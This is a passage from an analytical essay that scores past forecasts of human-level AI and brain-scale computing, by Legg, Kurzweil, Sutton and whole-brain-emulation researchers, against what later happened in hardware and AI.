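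### Whether computing power was still the obstacle

From these figures Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was probably right about the computing power needed to run a human-level program, because the fastest supercomputer of 2010 already exceeded Carlsmith's later estimate of the brain's computing power.

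Training needed far more computing power. Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 16 years on the 10^18 FLOP/s machine that Legg expected in 2020, and more than a million years on his two-card PC. Computing power therefore still limited the approach that developers followed. Legg partly allowed for this, writing that more computing power would help researchers search for algorithms and let less efficient ones succeed, so growth in computing would stay important.

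Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. There was good evidence that the brain learns from reward by a method close to one AI researchers already used, called temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects its prediction of future reward as new information comes in. Leading researchers told him they would understand this system within ten years. He expected the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be much harder to understand, and doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve the problem first, and thought that within ten years some mixture of deep belief networks and three or four other methods would yield models powerful enough to fill the cortex's role.

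None of the methods Legg listed turned out to be the one that mattered, but large language models fit his description of the kind of model he had in mind well. He described it as hierarchical, temporal and generative, meaning that it has many layers, deals with sequences and can produce new examples of what it has learned. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg compared a language model's weights to the synapses of the cortex, and the text it can attend to at one time to working memory. He thought such models still lacked a counterpart to the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day.

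Legg also gave Patel a different account of the forecast's origin. He said it dated from about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and that big things would follow. This account fits what happened better than the one in his 2009 post, but it is a recollection from two decades later. In the 2009 post, Legg did not mention the growth of data, and he wrote that he had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, which puts the start in 1999.

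### From three numbers to a curve

In 2009 Legg replaced his single date with a probability distribution. The most likely year (the mode) was still 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the years between 2030 and 2040. He was 90% confident that human-level AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 he repeated the mode and mean, described the distribution as log-normal, and said he was assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

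A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. For a waiting time this is a sensible shape, because the wait cannot be negative and long delays are more likely than equally large early arrivals. Two parameters, μ and σ, fix the whole curve:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 15 years from the start of 2010, and his mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves e^(1.5σ²) = 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, so σ² = 0.182 ÷ 1.5 = 0.122 and σ is about 0.35. The median is the mode multiplied by e^σ², which is 15 × 1.13 = 16.9 years, or near the end of 2026.

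Legg's 2009 forecast therefore implied roughly even odds that human-level AI would exist by December 2026. If "2025" and "2028" mean the middle of those years, the median moves to mid-2027 and the probability drops to 47%.

The curve also explains Legg's 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The period from the start of 2018 to the end of 2036 contains 89% of the curve, and it is very nearly the shortest period that does. It leaves under 2% of the probability before 2018 and about 9% after 2036. A range that left 5% on each side would run from 2019 to the start of 2040.

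### The 2011 interview

In a 2011 interview about the risks of AI, Legg answered a more standard question about the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The interviewer asked him to assume no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic conditions. His answers do not match the curve.

| Chance of arrival | Fitted to the 2009 mode and mean | 2011 interview |
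|---|---|---|
| 10% | late 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | end of 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | mid-2036 | 2050 |

The two middle dates are close, but the ranges are inconsistent. In 2009 Legg left only 10% for everything outside 2018 to 2036. In the interview he put 10% on 2018 or earlier and another 10% on dates after 2050, so about a fifth of his probability was outside the old range even without counting 2037 to 2050. The ranges differ most at the upper end, by about 14 years. The interviewer's assumption of peace and prosperity should, if anything, have narrowed the range. Legg still repeated his 2009 forecast unchanged later in the year of the interview.

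The wider range is easier to defend. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had already commented under the 2009 post that most people with comparable ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience probably did not share such tightly clustered predictions. If so, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% confident in a span of 18 years.

Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it to design AGI, and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that the sample was quite likely biased. Shulman then pointed to Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both fields, who disagreed with the estimates, especially the 90%. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right". He added that cognitive science was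 unlikely to help much with AGI because what he had seen of it seemed shaky and speculative, but he conceded that he had not had much exposure to it.

Shulman's argument was stronger. Legg defended his confidence by narrowing whose opinions counted to people who reasoned as he did, and their agreement added little because they shared his inputs. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year, but the same doubt applies to that match. Shulman objected to the forecast's width, and Legg's 90% confidence could be wrong even if his central date was good.

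### The "impressive proto-AGI"

In his December 2011 post, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning by the end of 2019. He expected it to have basic abilities in vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learnt rather than programmed in. It would also be able to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems with each of the four abilities, but no single system had all four. The first serious candidate for one was DeepMind's Gato, which Reed and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted data from 604 tasks, including text, images, button presses and robot arm movements, into a single stream of symbols and trained one network to predict what came next, much as developers train a language model. With the same weights, Gato could chat, caption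 pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It used the context to determine whether to produce words or actions.

That covers vision, movement and language, about two and a half years late. Reed and colleagues don't list sound among Gato's abilities, and its skill on unfamiliar problems was limited. A year later, DeepMind's robotics researchers reported in *RoboCat* (2023) that their agent adapted quickly to new real-world tasks, but it only operated robots. Sound came with large multimodal models. Google trained its Gemini models, first released at the end of 2023, on text, images, sound and video together, and in 2025 Google DeepMind released a version that also controls robots. By then a single family of models had every ability on Legg's list, and its vision and language abilities were far more than basic.

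A laboratory that set out in 2017 to satisfy the list might have managed it by 2019, since the component techniques existed. But Legg predicted that the system would actually exist, so his date was wrong. His description was otherwise good, and the system arrived two to six years late, depending on how strictly one reads the list.

### What Legg has predicted since

Legg still gives nearly the same date, but he is now more exact about what he is forecasting. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, although he had only given it a 50% chance.

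In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, a Google DeepMind podcast interview from December 2025, he repeated the 50% estimate and called this threshold "minimal AGI". He reserved "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds can, including inventing new theories in physics or composing great symphonies. He proposed testing for minimal AGI in two stages. An AI system would first have to match typical human performance on each of a large set of cognitive tasks. A team with access to the system's inner workings would then have a month or two to find something people can typically do that the system cannot. If the team failed, he would consider the threshold reached.

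Legg thought the systems of late 2025 failed that test. They were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job, and at visual reasoning, such as working out which of two cars is larger when one is further away. In September 2026 he was still saying that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In 2009 he had predicted that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

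In the 2025 interview Legg agreed that he was still at 50% by 2028 and added that the prediction was on his blog from 2009. The 2009 blog post gives 2028 as the mean of his forecast, and its curve gives 63% by the end of that year. The 50% figure comes from the 2011 interview.

A forecaster who later repeats the same probability for the same year has not kept the same forecast. Each year that passes without AGI removes the early part of the curve, so the chance of arrival by a fixed date should fall unless something else has changed the forecaster's mind. The last column of the table gives the chance that the 2009 curve assigns to the same period, given that AGI had not arrived when Legg spoke.

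| When Legg spoke | His estimate | The 2009 curve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 35% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 14% |

Legg's 2023 forecast was almost exactly what his old curve implied for that year. Since then he has become much more optimistic about the speed of progress than the curve would justify, even though his date has hardly moved. This is probably because of what he has seen AI systems do in the meantime, including at his own company. The comparison assumes that "roughly human level" in 2009, which his earlier post did not define, meant the same as "minimal AGI" does today. If he meant something closer to full AGI, the forecast to compare is the early 2030s, because he now expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. That would be several years after his original mean of 2028, but still within the range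 that Shulman thought too narrow.

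## Kurzweil and Sutton: a brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who has published predictions about computers, with dates, since 1990. Legg says his own forecast began with Kurzweil's 1999 book. Kurzweil popularized the idea that $1,000 would one day buy as much computing power as a brain has, and he predicted the year this would happen. Rich Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2015 he showed a chart of the same trend in computing power per dollar beside his own odds for human-level AI. Computing power per dollar has since grown more slowly than either man assumed. This slower growth made Kurzweil's hardware date at least fifteen years too early, but it barely affected Sutton's odds, which he did not calculate from the trend.

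### Kurzweil's estimate and his dates

Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, would come in 2045. He expected human-level AI well before then.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from three cases in which someone had reproduced a region's function in software, scaling each one up to the whole brain. Moravec's work on the retina gave 10^14 calculations per second. Lloyd Watts, who modelled the auditory system, needed about 10^11 to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum used about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 to be conservative. He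 thought copying a particular person's mind would take about 10^19, because the program would have to follow individual synapses.

He took the agreement between the three estimates as a sign that the method worked. But all three rest on the assumption that a program that imitates a region's known function does everything the region does, so Carlsmith's objection to the retina figure also applies to the other two. None of the three regions mainly handles language or planning.

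Kurzweil projected from his chart that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, 10^16 calculations per second, in 2025. Personal computers in 2005 ran at a little over 10^9. He then brought the date forward because special-purpose chips, like those already in video games, could do repetitive calculations up to a thousand times more cheaply, which he thought would save about eight years. Idle computers on the Internet might add another factor of 100 to 1,000. He concluded that it was reasonable to expect the brain's hardware capacity for $1,000 "by around 2020", the year usually quoted. In an article for Scientific American he gave the same year and added that by 2029 the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains.

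Kurzweil expected software to take about a decade longer than hardware. He predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by the end of the 2020s, and bet that one would do so by 2029. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain data were growing as fast, and researchers soon turned new data into working models. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time, and the ten-year figure was a guess.

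Kurzweil also believed that the growth of computing per dollar was itself speeding up, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He therefore thought errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered. If the estimate was a thousand times too low, the singularity would come about eight years later, and if it was a billion times too low, about 21 years later. With a constant doubling time of 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chips, the same errors would delay it by 17 and 51 years.

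### The price of 10^16

The early results seemed to support him. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. One correct prediction was that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. He allowed up to $600 for a graphics card, such as an NVIDIA model with a theoretical peak of 0.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and $400 for the rest of the machine. Chipmakers still advertise AI hardware by its theoretical peak, so it was fair to mark the prediction correct.

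Kurzweil graded some of his other predictions more generously. He had predicted that by 2009 supercomputers would match the brain, whose capacity he then put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The machine he cited ran at just over 10^15. He called the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a machine of the right speed for 2012, which it did deliver, and because his predictions were for decades, not exact years. He also gave full marks to a prediction that idle computers on the Internet would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain. His best example was Folding@home, a volunteer project that ran at 3.9 × 10^15, about a fifth of his figure for the brain.

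Other graders have been much harsher. Volunteers found the predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, and judged more than half of those for 2019 strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). The programmer Dan Luu, who compared the records of several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, compared with Kurzweil's own figure of 86%. Vague wording probably explains much of the gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines his 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If the claim is read loosely enough to count as correct, it was already true when he made it, because people were carrying smartphones.

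A price forecast is much harder to reinterpret. Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 bought about 10^12 calculations per second in 2009. To reach 10^16 in 2020, that amount had to double every ten months, but the price-performance of graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years.

At Epoch AI's average price for AI chips at the end of 2025, 10^16 operations per second cost about $57,000 at 8 bits and $230,000 at 32 bits. Google's TPU v6e was the most cost-effective chip on sale or in use. Enough of them for 10^16 operations per second at 8 bits cost about $22,000, counting only what Google paid its manufacturing partners. Gaming hardware is closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, but it is only a little cheaper at 32 bits. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 in 2022, and enough of them for 10^16 operations per second would cost about $190,000 at that price.

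Kurzweil's later brain estimate makes his record look better. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he derived an estimate of 10^14 calculations per second from newer neuroscience. He said this had also been his figure in 2005, and he had used a range up to 10^16 only to be conservative. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters if price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Brain estimate | Precision | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 buys it |
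|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 8 bits | $570 | about the end of 2024 |
| 10^14 | 32 bits | $2,300 | about the end of 2027 |
| 10^16 | 8 bits | $57,000 | about 2035 |
| 10^16 | 32 bits | $230,000 | about 2039 |

The fair test is 10^16 calculations per second, because Kurzweil used that number to reach the 2020 date. By that test, he was off by 15 to 19 years. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would reduce the error by about a year, while including the servers and buildings around the chips would increase it by several. With his lower estimate and 8-bit arithmetic, he was off by only about five years, and his chart's original date of 2025 was right.

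### Why the AI date outlived the hardware date

If human-level AI required a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, a delay of 15 to 19 years in reaching that price would have moved Kurzweil's date from 2029 to the mid-2040s. Few people would now make that adjustment. Legg, for example, puts the odds of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

One reason is that nobody needed the hardware to cost $1,000. Kurzweil correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 operations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer passed that speed in November 2011. By Grace's reasoning, a machine that replaces a skilled worker is worth about a million dollars, and by early 2023 the chips needed for 10^16 operations per second at 32 bits cost about $570,000. The Colossus 2 data centre has a peak speed about 150,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for one brain.

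The other reason is that Kurzweil made a separate forecast for the software, and AI developers built it differently than he expected. He thought researchers would work out the brain's methods from scans and then program them, but developers instead trained large neural networks on text. So he was wrong about the price of hardware and the source of the software, and heavy spending on training made up for both errors. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his date will have been right even though most of his argument for it was wrong.

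Kurzweil's broader claim, that exponential growth in computing would drive progress in AI, has held up better. It is close to the argument that Legg drew from the 1999 book, and it does not depend on the $1,000 threshold or on brain scans.

Kurzweil's date of 2045, by contrast, already accounts for the whole world's spending on computing. He assumed that people would spend $1 trillion a year and that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. The hardware built in one year would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. AI Impacts found it unclear why a singularity would require a billion times that capacity, when a much smaller multiple might be enough. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second at 8 bits. That is 39 doublings short of his figure, or 66 years at the recent rate, which gives a date in the early 2090s. Spending a hundred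 times more would bring it forward by only about 11 years. At that rate, computing will not be as cheap by 2045 as he predicted, so a singularity by then would have to come about some other way.

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and had set up an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because researchers had only begun to understand the brain and progress would have to speed up massively.

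They also doubted that the acceleration would come. Kurzweil assumed that knowledge of the brain would grow exponentially, like computing. Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake", because researchers find more variation in the brain the closer they look. As quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Existing AI did not impress them either. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, but they considered its knowledge brittle and limited to its domain.

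In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen cited only a 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was playing on. In *How to Create a Mind*, he answered the argument about complexity by saying that the genome contains only about 25 million bytes of information for building a brain, so the basic design must be fairly simple. He attributed the rest of the complexity to growth and to the repetition of the same kind of pattern-recognizing circuit about 300 million times. The science writer Matt Ridley found this persuasive.

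Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. Fifteen years later, specialists still disagree about how much detail a faithful brain simulation needs, and nobody has extracted the software of intelligence from brain scans. If progress in AI had depended on understanding the brain, Kurzweil's date of 2029 would now look hopeless.

Allen and Greaves held that building such software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, as the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) record. This was a mistake, since developers of language models did not have that understanding. They chose a general design, used a great deal of text and computation, and let training determine the rest. They still understand only part of how the finished models work. This was the third route, building from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had considered and judged by the AI of 2011.

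Kurzweil's point about the genome fits what happened better than his plan does. The program that trains a language model is short, while the resulting model consists of billions of numbers. A simple design repeated many times was enough to produce fluent language, as he had argued it would be in the brain. But he used the argument to show that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain, which they didn't need to do to build language models.

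AI Impacts thought the disagreement depended on how fast useful understanding of the brain was growing, and that better measures of progress in neuroscience would help settle it. Such measures would have supported Allen and Greaves and led to the wrong forecast for AI.

### Sutton's odds

In *Creating Human-level AI*, slides for a 2015 talk, Sutton gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never arrives. He called this an educated guess. The 10% mostly covered the possibility that people destroy themselves first, since he thought the economic incentives to build AI would otherwise be too strong to resist or forbid.

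Sutton then showed Moravec's 1998 chart of computing power per $1,000, captioned as doubling every 18 months. He gave no estimate of the brain's computing power and no year in which the two would meet, so there is no hardware date to score. For the chips that AI developers use, the 18-month doubling time was only slightly too short. Over the nine years from NVIDIA's P100 to its GB300, it would have multiplied price-performance by 64. The actual figure was about 37, which is less than one doubling short.

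A log-normal curve, the shape Legg used, drawn through Sutton's two dates with 10% set aside for "never", gives about a 15% chance of human-level AI by December 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived, as Legg maintained in September, that counts slightly in favour of Sutton's forecast, which made this outcome likely. Someone who had kept to the same curve since 2015, adjusting only for the years that had passed without human-level AI, would now give it about a 12% chance by 2030 and 41% by 2040. Those chances are low compared with Legg's, which shows that a forecaster can learn much more from eleven years of AI progress than from the passing of time.

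Sutton's slides also define the creation of human-level AI as the time when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. A system that could do everything people do would arguably not meet this definition if its makers did not understand why it worked.

### The Go projection

One of Sutton's slides showed the strength of the best computer Go programs over time, with the statement that projecting the trend "suggests a computer will be world champion in 2025". In March 2016, little more than a year after the talk, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. The projection was nine years too late if that match counts, or eight by a stricter test, the May 2017 match in which a later version won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

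The trend on the slide came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programmers adopted around 2006. Go has far too many continuations for a computer to examine them all, and it is hard to write a formula for who is ahead. A Monte Carlo program avoids both problems by playing thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, and concentrating on the moves that win most often. With this method, programs such as MoGo, Crazy Stone and Zen improved from weak club players to strong amateurs in less than ten years.

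AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks. David Silver, Sutton's former doctoral student, led the work, and he and his colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2016. They trained a policy network to select moves worth considering, using about 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, up from 44% for the best earlier programs, and they then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained a value network to estimate the winner from a position alone, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. The search could then ignore most bad moves and judge a position without always playing the game to the end.

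It also had far more hardware than its rivals. Silver's team compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 processors | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors and 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

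The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Of the 1,211 Elo points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo, about 960 came with the networks and a fairly modest computer, and the other 250 with more than twenty times the hardware. So the size of the computer used during play was not the main reason the trend broke. Computing power mattered more in training, which took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, and the resulting networks made each simulated game more informative. The version that beat Ke Jie was stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol, though it ran on 4 of Google's AI chips instead of 48.

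Sutton's chart showed two trends, one for conventional search and a much steeper one for Monte Carlo programs. A forecaster who had extended the conventional line in 2004 would have been badly wrong within a few years. Sutton extended the newer line as though no third method would come along. But a few slides away, he described how deep learning had taken over speech and object recognition in the previous two or three years, and he listed both Go and vision as fields where large-scale computation had beaten human ideas. AlphaGo combined deep learning with Monte Carlo search.

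This is the opposite of Kurzweil's error, which was to expect computing to get cheaper faster than it did. The price of computing depends on chip factories and rarely jumps, but a better method can suddenly make a performance curve for the old one irrelevant. This happens unusually easily in Go because the rules give a program a perfect simulator, so it can generate as much practice as its computing power allows. Most human work has no such simulator.

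### Sutton on language models

The general argument of the 2015 slides has held up better than the projection. Sutton distinguished "design", in which researchers build in their own ideas of how intelligence works, from "meta-design", in which they choose only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. He thought design had always appealed more in the short run but meta-design had won in the long run. He made this argument again in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which many AI researchers now treat as the case for training ever larger models. The slides also described AI as moving towards generality, approximation, massive computation and learning without labelled examples, and language models have all four.

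Sutton does not think language models lead to human-level AI. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called them an amazing and unanticipated scientific breakthrough, but said fluent language was "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main objection is that their weights never change once training ends, so they can't learn from their own experience as animals do. He regards them as both an example of the bitter lesson and a warning from it, because they improved enormously by using so much computation but got their knowledge from text that people wrote. He expects the limited supply of that text to hold them back.

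Developers hope that synthetic data will get around this limit. Sutton called this a big mistake, because the world is far more complicated than any simulation of it. His co-founder Khurram Javed said that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. Sutton said games and mathematical proof are exceptions, because the program already knows the exact result of each move or step. Elsewhere, it would have to learn a model of the world and plan with it, which he thinks no existing system does properly.

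The interviewers objected that language models can learn from what a user tells them during a conversation, and that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates one of its models from users' behaviour. Javed accepted Cursor as an example of continual learning but thought it inefficient, since the company needs data from thousands of users for each update and cannot teach the model one person's preferences. Legg also lists learning over a long period among the weaknesses of current systems, so the gap is real. Sutton's figure of a quarter is harder to assess, because he did not explain how he would measure intelligence and because an ability that makes up a large part of what animals do may still be quick to add.

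Sutton and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to supply what they think is missing. They want a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed said that today's hardware can't do this, since storing that many parameters would probably use more than 20 watts by itself, but that it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton explained why with the rule from his 2015 slide. If computing doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so something that needs 2,000 watts today will need 20. If energy efficiency improves only as fast as the price-performance of AI chips has since 2023, the hundredfold gain will take a little over eleven years.

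## Forecasts of simulating a whole human brain

Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's methods and then program them. Whole brain emulation would instead copy a brain without first working out how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the standard version of this plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They argued that an emulator needs only a database of the brain's parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If they were right, researchers would not have to solve the problem that Allen and Greaves thought would stop Kurzweil. They would still have to scan a brain and build a computer that could run the result, and hardware trends seemed to show when such a computer would be available.

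### The dates in the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large brain regions down to quantum states. Their workshop participants thought the three in the table below most plausible. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a brain in real time. They based these years on two trends in price-performance, which was improving tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and seemed to be improving tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

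| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, recalculated | Ordinary computers | AI chip prices since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 | 2030–2037 |
| Electrical behaviour | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 | 2052–2069 |
| Chemistry | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 | 2069–2094 |

The recalculated column is there because the printed supercomputer dates do not follow from the formula behind them. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, which reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, or 10^7 FLOP/s per dollar:

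FLOP/s per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((year − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

Getting 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million takes 10^12 FLOP/s per dollar, almost five factors of ten more than Roadrunner offered. At 3.7 years per factor of ten, the formula gives 2026. It gives the printed date of 2019 only for a machine costing $100 million, and the same is true of the printed dates 2033 and 2044. The column therefore seems to show when the leading supercomputer of the day, at Roadrunner's price, would be fast enough. A $1 million machine would come seven years later. Grace and others repeated 2019 as the date for a $1 million machine.

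At the end of 2025, the first level cost this much in AI chips:

- at 32 bits, 10^18 ÷ (4.4 × 10^10) ≈ $23 million
- at 8 bits, 10^18 ÷ (1.75 × 10^11) ≈ $5.7 million

Cutting the hardware price from $23 million to $1 million takes 4.5 doublings of price-performance, and cutting it from $5.7 million takes 2.5. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it did from 2023 to 2025, that will take 4.3 to 7.7 years, until 2030 to 2033. At the slower rate of 2006 to 2021, a doubling every 2.46 years, it will take 6.2 to 11.1 years, until 2032 to 2037. Across both rates, the hardware would arrive 11 to 18 years after the printed date of 2019, 4 to 11 years after the recalculated date, and 5 to 12 years before the date based on ordinary computers. Including the cost of servers, buildings and power would add several years.

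The supercomputer trend failed because Sandberg and Bostrom treated the price of the top machines as constant while their speed grew. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a recent exascale machine at $600 million, six times Roadrunner's. If it cost that much, El Capitan delivers nearly 300 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Roadrunner did, compared with about 20,000 times under the formula. The 2019 date was much better as a forecast of the fastest machine alone, since Frontier passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022.

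The trend for ordinary computers was too slow for a different reason. It started from desktop processors at 2.3 million FLOP/s per dollar. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate about whether consumer graphics chips already offered about 5 billion, and said an emulation able to use them would gain several orders of magnitude. Anyone running an emulation now would use graphics chips. For the end of 2025, the two formulas give 2.3 × 10^9 and 7.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar. The actual 32-bit figure of 4.4 × 10^10 is almost exactly midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

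Memory fell further short of the forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019, $1 million would also buy the 8,000 terabytes of memory that the first level needs. Memory chips cost a few dollars a gigabyte that year, so that much memory would have cost over $20 million.

All these dates depend on rough estimates of the brain. The inputs for the first level are 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. Sandberg and Bostrom said that their numbers were debatable, and that another factor of ten would add only about five years. Their estimate for the second level is even rougher. They assumed 10^15 compartments, the small segments into which modellers divide a neuron, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think that five per neuron can probably capture how its branches process signals, and that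 a cluster like xAI's first Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, could simulate a human brain at that level of detail. If five are enough, the hardware for the second level already exists, but if 10,000 are needed, Colossus 2 has only about a seventh of the necessary speed.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, directed the Blue Brain Project, which was building a detailed simulation of rat cortex on an IBM supercomputer. In 2006 he was cautious about the larger goal, saying in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us". Three years later he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that a detailed artificial human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'* for the BBC. No change in computers between 2006 and 2009 justified so much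 shorter a forecast.

He did not succeed, as a 2019 article reposted by Orbiter noted on the tenth anniversary. Blue Brain's most complete result by then was a 2015 reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons.

The forecast still attracted funding, and in 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a grant of €1 billion over ten years. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's management and narrow approach. After a review, the project replaced its leadership and turned mostly to brain atlases, databases and shared computing tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain.

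A shortage of computing power does not explain the failure. Projecting the 2025 price back at Epoch AI's doubling times gives about 2013 or 2014 as the year when $1 billion would have bought graphics chips with a combined 32-bit peak of 10^18 FLOP/s, and about 2018 for a complete system. A project with that budget could have owned the hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's first level before Markram's ten years were up, but it would have had no brain data to load onto it.

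### Modha and Eliasmith count neurons

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM aimed for scale, using much simpler neurons. In 2009 it simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has, on 147,456 processors. The group projected that a machine with about 880,000 processors would be able to run a simulation at the scale of the human cortex by 2019, and that a real-time simulation would take about 10^18 FLOP/s.

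Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling Modha's claim about simulating a cat cortex a hoax. The simulation modeled neurons as points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and Markram thought this was too crude to justify comparing it with an animal. Neither man could settle the dispute by experiment, because no one had a test of whether a simulation worked like a cat's cortex.

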